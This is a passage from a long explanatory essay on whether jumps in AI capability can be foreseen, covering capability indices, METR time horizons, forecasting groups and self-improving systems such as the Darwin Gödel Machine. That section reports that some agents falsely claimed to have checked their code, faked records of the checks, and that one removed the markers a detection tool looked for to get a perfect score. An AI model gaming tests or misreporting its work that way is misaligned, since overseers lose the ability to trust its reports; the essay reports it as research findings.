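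ECI has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro had seven weeks before, while a trend of 14 points a year would have given a gain of 1.9. The 90% interval for each model is more than 5 points wide, so the larger gain may not reflect faster progress. A single release would have to score far above the trend for anyone to be confident that it was a jump, and a smaller change takes several releases to confirm.

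Adding harder tasks is one remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. Even in the revised set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the recent trend will be wrong.

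Public measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result. Real work often has none of these features. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

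Developers can also use tasks of this kind most easily for reinforcement learning, because the program that marks the test can supply the reward, so models get a great deal of practice at them. To avoid overestimating what models can do elsewhere, METR would have to build automatic tests that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, and it describes this as hard in its note. Task selection is another problem, because METR mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and AI, but it may still be choosing the kinds of task that models are about to learn.

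AI ability varies widely between fields. According to the note, time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, as a person would. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so the main software trend may still be a fair guide to the rate of progress in fields where models remain weak.

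Task length doesn't always predict difficulty, either. Using SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that models were no less likely to succeed at the better-paid jobs, though these presumably take longer. According to METR's note, the reason is unclear.

In November 2026 METR published new results that partly meet these objections. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research, which are also getting harder to measure, according to the rest of the title. The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had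 to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this result is better evidence about self-improvement than another programming score. However, a result of zero gives no trend to extend. A model could score zero whether it is years from designing a useful test or nearly able to. Scores stuck at chance were ambiguous in the same way for the emergent abilities of earlier models. Grading the proposals on a finer scale and giving older models the same assignment would show whether models are improving.

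In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger criticism that extrapolations from METR's graph and ECI greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

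Such data avoids the bias towards tidy tasks, but it reflects what staff choose to hand over as well as what AI can do. Staff may keep long tasks for themselves out of habit or because checking the result would take too long. Five months is also a short time to establish a trend. Naam's evidence counts most against using time horizons to predict how much work AI will take over, a use METR itself advises against.

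According to METR's note, it is very uncertain how much a longer time horizon would speed up research. An agent with twice the time horizon may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate the gain, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves, none of which is included in a time horizon.

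### Does capability have a unit?

Even with a perfect set of tasks, the relative size of two improvements would depend on which measure is plotted on the vertical axis. Between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later, ECI rose by 21 points and the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 2 hours. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ECI rose by 5 points and the time horizon rose from about 5.3 hours to 12. The first improvement was about four times as large as the second in ECI points, but less than a third as large in hours.

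AI researchers can usually agree on which of two models is more capable, but they have no agreed way to establish that one improvement was twice as large as another. Seismologists know that one step in earthquake magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so they don't have to argue about whether magnitude or energy is the correct scale. AI researchers have no equivalent of energy. Claims about acceleration depend on the size of improvements, and stretching or squeezing the capability axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line without changing the order of the models.

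Counting doublings of the time horizon, rather than hours, removes most of the disagreement. GPT-4 to o3 is then 5.1 doublings and Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.2, a ratio close to the one for ECI. The data don't determine which unit to use. Doublings may be better for describing ability, since somewhat harder tasks often take people many times longer. Hours may be better for describing economic value, because people are paid by the hour and a tool that can replace a week's work may be worth several times as much as one that can replace a day's.

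Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

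This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. The horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes for o1 in December, so the leading models were crossing the easy stretch at the time. It can't explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days.

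ECI doesn't depend on human times, but its units depend on the logistic curve in its formula. That curve makes the step from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to the step from 50% to 73%, and Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. This would remove the acceleration entirely only if a point of ECI in the range that reasoning models have covered represented less than half as much progress as a point below that range.

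The natural reply is that ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all show acceleration at around the same time, which we wouldn't expect if it were only an accident of one scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also reports that AECI accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% time horizon.

However, the measures are less independent than they look. All three use logistic curves and depend heavily on programming or mathematics. Any two quantities that rise steadily from one model to the next will also be closely correlated, whatever they measure. More importantly, people design benchmarks around the models of the day. When reasoning models arrived, researchers wrote many new tests of multi-step reasoning, which separate such models sharply. METR's scale also spans different sets of tests, combining very short software tasks with much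 longer ones from other collections. If the formulas don't fully correct for the change in tests, steady progress would seem to accelerate on several measures at once, just as the best models moved from the old tests to the new ones.

The WeirdML result fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a real acceleration limited to the skills that developers trained. Giving the same large set of varied tasks to models from before and after 2024 would help distinguish the two. The set would have to include tasks that nobody had used for training, and enough easy ones for the older models to score above zero.

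Some findings do not depend on the scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model without long reasoning, scored 137.6 on ECI in February 2025. The reasoning model o1-mini had come within a point of that score more than five months earlier, and o3 was far ahead by April. Stretching the scale would not change those dates or put GPT-4.5 above o3, so the reasoning models had pulled ahead, at least on the benchmarks in ECI.

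Forecasters can use the same idea by predicting when a model will first complete a particular piece of work, instead of predicting its score on an index. For example, they could predict when, if ever, METR's staff will first accept a test that an AI has designed. The date would be the same whichever scale is used to measure capability.

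## Have past jumps in AI capability been foreseen?

Past jumps in AI capability have mostly not been foreseen. Trend lines have predicted ordinary AI progress fairly well over periods of several months, but the clearest jump of 2026 surprised people who follow the trends closely. One leading group of forecasters gave a speed-up in AI progress less than a 4% chance, then concluded three months later that it had probably happened. Very large jumps were uncommon in other technologies, though someone watching the right measurements could have foreseen a few of them.

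### Would a weaker version come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very powerful AI to have obvious forerunners. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the real thing, so someone will build it first. That weaker system would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more powerful AI would. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who discussed the essay in 2021, disagree mainly about how much weaker systems will have changed the world before superintelligent AI exists.

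Most inventions have clumsier predecessors, but a predecessor's effect may be much smaller, because some effects have a threshold. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't explode at all. AI research may have no such threshold, since a system that can do most of a project is still very useful if people do the rest.

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't tell that it is near. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Everyone else is in an even worse position to judge, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know. Researchers also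 tend to judge a problem's difficulty by their present tools, although they will have better ones by the time they solve it.

At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best results at the time were between 50 and 60%. Within months, a published result reached about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but made it look much less safe.

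The "fire alarm" of the title comes from a 1968 experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be warning signs before advanced AI arrives, but claims that people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

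Christiano's forerunners could therefore exist without anyone recognizing how close the next step is. The Wright brothers had flown gliders, and physicists already knew about fission when Fermi made his estimate. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are surprising, and he doesn't count the times experts said "decades" and were right. Wright and Fermi were also giving personal impressions, which are weak evidence of how well a forecaster could do by extending a measured trend. Yudkowsky accepts that confident predictions may be possible one or two years ahead.

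### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides some of the missing counts. The research group looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, chose measures such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collected historical records. It then expressed each new record as years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

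Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these jumps came from patchy data, so AI Impacts separately counted those that were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Fourteen jumps of more than a century met this standard. Ten events caused them, and they occurred in 12 of the trends (32%).

That percentage is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often technologies jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the staff deliberately looked for abrupt cases, so the sample is heavily skewed towards them. Even the famous cases often turned out to be gradual. A later survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, covered eight of the technologies AI Impacts had studied and listed seven as plausibly having large jumps. According to a comment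 on the survey, AI Impacts had measured a jump in only three of the eight.

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the present AI boom, won in 2012. The AlexNet comparison rests on only two earlier years of results. A ten-year threshold is also far too high for modern AI. Anthropic's index, AECI, had been rising by about 13.6 points a year before April 2026, so a ten-year jump would be about 136 points. The total improvement from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5 was about 35 points.

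Individual cases are more useful than totals for judging whether a jump could have been foreseen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a missile without power for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, at roughly 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. Rockets were improving faster than planes, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range. When they did, in 1957, the record jumped by about 500 years of progress. Someone could have predicted this from the speed of rockets, but not from the Atlantic record alone. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, had a similar cause, because planes had been getting faster for years before they could fly that far. Skill at an AI task can build up unnoticed in the same way when a benchmark gives no partial credit.

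Other jumps depended on new science. Over a thousand years, conventional explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. No trend in explosives pointed to this, though some physicists expected it. Physicists also understood a 1957 theory to mean that no material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1987, researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

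The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve a researcher fits. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that one.

### How well do trend lines predict the next models?

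Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. They scored the predictions only on models that set a new record.

Two of the methods predict benchmark scores directly, one from the compute used in training and the other from the release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a benchmark score:

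ability = c × (date or log compute) + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to past models. One measure of ability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

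| Forecast based on | Direct | Through Arena rating | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used only the date and a summary of earlier scores. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date predicts well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But few models set records, so the differences between the forecasting methods may be partly due to luck. An error of 8 points is small for planning purposes, but a forecast with that error can miss a fairly large improvement between two successive models.

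In early 2025, the researchers also forecast future scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. They expected the best models to score 54% with a simple setup by January 2026, and 87% with the best available one. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that use more computing time while answering. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the higher forecast was a little too optimistic. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much scores depend on elicitation, meaning how well the setup draws out a model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' own simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

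Predicting an acceleration is harder because there may be no past example to fit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, instead surveyed 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who had done very well in general forecasting contests. It asked whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress by "effective compute", or how much more compute developers would have needed to get the same improvement without better methods.

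The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median answer to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%. Neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be very informative, and many already expected it by 2027.

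With only 18 participants, the exact percentages don't mean much, and nobody can score the answers yet. The study is more useful as a record of what evidence the participants would have found persuasive. Success on month-long projects would have removed most of the disagreement between the groups, but both would still have thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

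In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI can already do in part, but much less so for tasks it can't do at all. One reason is that forecasters tend to imagine future AI as a better version of today's AI.

He gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether programmers could write rules for every situation, just as neural networks were making such rules unnecessary. Later writers described AI as a technology for making predictions, which fit the systems of the 2010s but not the chatbots and image generators that followed. A 2016 table of AI's important abilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

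Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do the task. Training data and computing power comparable to a person's are already available for most tasks, so only a good enough learning method is missing. He assumes that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one, and that AI developers have used up to 10^30 so far. The amount they will need could then lie anywhere in the remaining 15 powers of ten. If developers increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%.

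This reasoning avoids the mistake of treating a score of zero as evidence that an ability is far away. But the 20% comes mostly from the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and the calculation can't identify which new model will bring a particular ability. The hint-based forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues seem more promising for that purpose, but they need known solutions, and Erdil is most interested in work for which there are no good benchmarks.

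### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Its AECI score was about 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier leading models. At the trend's rate of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have reached that score about five months later.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected companies. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old line, which is within the margin of error, so someone who saw only Anthropic's generally available models would have seen no jump.

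To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it. It tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the slopes for two of the breaks.

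| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The larger ratio depends almost entirely on the score and release date of one model, Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.6, the second line covers two months and has only Mythos Preview at its far end. An error of 1 point in that model's score changes the slope by about 6 points a year, compared with less than 3 if the break is at Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the rise after Opus 4.6 would have looked half as steep.

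The score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and concluded that a different reasonable selection could make the new model look stronger or weaker. It also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

Neither steep trend fits the scores of later models well. From a starting score of about 161, read from Anthropic's graph, the best score would have reached about 178 after three months at 67.4 points a year, or about 168 at 28.8 points a year. In July 2026 Anthropic reported 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so scores from different reports aren't exactly comparable. Even so, over those months Mythos Preview looks more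 like a single step up than the start of a much faster trend.

Mythos Preview's size is a plausible explanation for the jump. Leaked information described a new class of models larger than the Opus class. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the jump to this extra size, which would explain why Opus 4.7 stayed on the trend line. Opus 4.8 also stayed on it, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and found no significant contribution from AI assistance, but it did not publish the details. Size and human research could both be correct explanations. Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from it, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview sped up later research.

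*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits to having "completely failed to anticipate this" jump, although an earlier article by the same writer had speculated about the pace of development. A line fitted to release dates contains no information about an unusually large model that a company is about to finish. Anthropic knew the size of the model before training it, so it was better placed to foresee the jump than anyone outside the company.

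After the jump, the same writer calculated that if progress stayed about three times as fast, the length of software task that AI could complete would double every month and exceed five years of human work by the end of 2026. The writer thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Over the next three months, that judgment proved more accurate than the extrapolation.

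### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its predictions in enough detail for others to compare them. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario, AI agents become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

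| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

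The December 2025 revision, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came largely from the group now expecting AI to speed up AI research less in the years before it could fully automate coding. Some newspapers made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, according to a summary of AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median is the date by which the group thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, and the most likely year can come well before it if there is a substantial chance of a long delay. The forecasters' own medians had moved more gradually.

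*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, introduced a forecast based on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so in the simple version of the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months. He thought uplift would be about 20 when AI could replace a company's human programmers. On these estimates, AI would reach that point in May 2028, because uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

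The result is very sensitive to the starting estimates, which came partly from surveys and judgment. An informal poll of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4, and the group derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those two figures give a date of May 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR experiment that METR thought was biased downward. That bound and a 5-month doubling time give a date in spring 2030.

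The group also made forecasts from revenue and from METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate measurements would be.

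Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%, and the other authors' versions had put it even lower. The estimated speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged that real events were moving only 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario.

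The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which nobody had measured directly. METR said it would not be surprised by a total factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true factor is 1.3 and AI accounts for the same share of it, then AI is speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, and the August model did much better than it seems. Anthropic had more information than the forecasters, and shortly before METR's finding, its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that its models' contribution to speeding up research was "in line with current trends". Yudkowsky expected evidence like this, which people can reasonably interpret in different ways.

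Lifland and colleagues responded with several new forecasts for when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating recent progress in research judgment gave July or September 2027. Most of the other simple methods gave dates later in 2027, and one based on staff reports of AI's help gave mid-2028. They also kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This repair is risky because it relies on the few simulations that happened to match that surprising estimate. If the model missed because its structure was wrong, those simulations may also be wrong about the future. Lifland and colleagues had some ideas about why the model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

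Forecasts can reasonably change in both directions, because forecasters who kept revising in the same direction would be ignoring a pattern in their own mistakes. But the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts several years later and then most of the way back within a year, and both changes depended mainly on its estimate of how much AI was already helping with AI research. The project's model takes this poorly measured number as an input rather than calculating it, and small differences in it move the predicted date by years.

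Personal judgment did not reliably correct the model either. At the time of *AI 2027*, the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Eli Lifland expected one in 2030, to allow for problems the model left out. In August 2026 he thought his later date looked more accurate, and he again made his forecast later than the model's. By November he and his colleagues all expected an even more capable system, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

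## Can an AI foresee what its successor will be able to do?

An AI can partly foresee what its successor will be able to do. Language models can pick the better of two proposed AI experiments more often than chance, and they get much better at this after learning from the results of earlier experiments. But they often misjudge how large an improvement will be, and the self-improving systems built so far still depend on testing each change.

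### Improvement by proof

In principle, an AI could avoid trial and error by proving in advance that a change to itself would help. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be quite bad, and a second program that searches for proofs. It takes as given a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber adds that the axioms include whatever the designer knows about the machine's environment.

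1. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible new program and an attempted proof that switching to it would increase expected utility.
2. It checks each proof against the axioms.
3. When it finds a valid proof, the machine installs the new program. This can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. According to Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), this makes every rewrite globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

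The guarantee covers only changes whose benefit follows from the axioms. If the machine sorts lists by a slow method, a short proof can show that a faster method gives the same output in fewer steps for every possible list. But if the machine is a language model and the change is a new mix of training data, the benefit depends on the values that billions of weights will have after training and on what people will ask the model to do. Nobody knows how to write axioms that define a good answer to all those requests. A proof could instead follow a fixed training run and test step by step, but this would take at least as much work as running them.

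*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Gödel machine was not feasible to implement until powerful language-model agents appeared. The systems researchers then built used testing instead of proof.

A machine that relies on proof would also have trouble trusting a successor of the same kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Because of Vingean uncertainty, it can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. It has to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

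Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. According to the theorem, if such a system can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that could prove that conditional for every X could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

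The agent can avoid the contradiction by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial solutions. The problem applies only to guarantees by proof. Like a human engineer, an AI doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is sound to estimate from test results that its successor is 95% likely to be better.

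### Improvement by testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Darwin Godel Machine*, works by testing. It improves coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run programs. The system rewrites only the software, and the language model stays the same throughout. Each round has four steps:

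1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of tasks that it failed and changes its own code to fix a weakness.
3. The new agent attempts a small number of benchmark tasks, and goes on to more if it does well.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

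After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of software problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from changes such as better editing tools and having the agent review its own solutions. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The system did not have to predict which changes would work. The best agent descended from agents that had scored lower than their parents, so a forecaster who judged each agent by its score would have abandoned the line that produced it. When Zhang and colleagues let the system build only on the newest agent, it made much less progress.

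A weakness of testing is that the system will improve whatever the test measures. Some agents claimed to have checked their code when they had not, and faked records of the checks. When researchers scored agents on avoiding these false claims, one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection software looked for.

Several later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants, so a mediocre agent can count as promising if its descendants do well. This is a kind of foresight about successors, but it comes from testing successors that already exist. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

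The original system could not change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Hyperagents may find a better way to search, but it still has to test the results.

A round of tests that costs a few hundred dollars is affordable. Testing a successor with newly trained weights costs far more, so knowing beforehand which changes are worth trying would be very useful.

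### Picking the better experiment

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict, without running experiments, which of two research ideas will win on more of a given set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. The ideas and results came from conference papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

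GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that looked up older papers. Fine-tuning it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its accuracy to 77%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit, with small fine-tuned models matching or beating leading general ones.

The 51.9% may understate GPT-4.1's ability before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, while one that guessed at random but picked the same idea both times would score 50%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from greater consistency.

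The fine-tuned model could also have learned shortcuts, such as favoring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues checked 289 possible shortcuts. The model averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut would give the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it would give the wrong one. Shortcuts may have helped, but none of those tested could account for most of the model's success.

The comparison with human experts is less secure. On 45 pairs about language models, the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight raises the experts' score to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend before committing to a project.

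Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished research, whose results it could not have seen. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so it would also help to know how many pairs a forecaster would get right by always choosing the existing method.

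### Learning from past experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 read records of past experiments before it predicted new ones. They had 2,653 records of changes to how models are trained or run, from experiments that took about 172,000 hours of H100 chip time. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and the largest model had about 7 billion.

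The researchers measured how well Claude ranked new experiments by their results. Across five sets of experiments, the records raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

On one of these sets, Wang and colleagues compared how much records, a better model and more reasoning each helped. The weakest of 13 language models did better with records than the strongest did without them. Increasing Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

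If this holds more generally, a self-improving AI would still need experiments as it became more intelligent. Much of its foresight would come from trials that it or someone else had already run. A far more capable AI might learn more from the record of each trial, though, and comparing today's models can't show how much more.

Some of the knowledge carries over to new settings. When Claude had records only from other pretraining projects, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But similar experiments can have opposite results. One comparison method, which looked up similar past experiments, predicted that a version of the training algorithm Muon would help a small model called Nanochat, because such changes had usually helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the new version made it worse. Claude predicted the size of the setback almost exactly, even without records.

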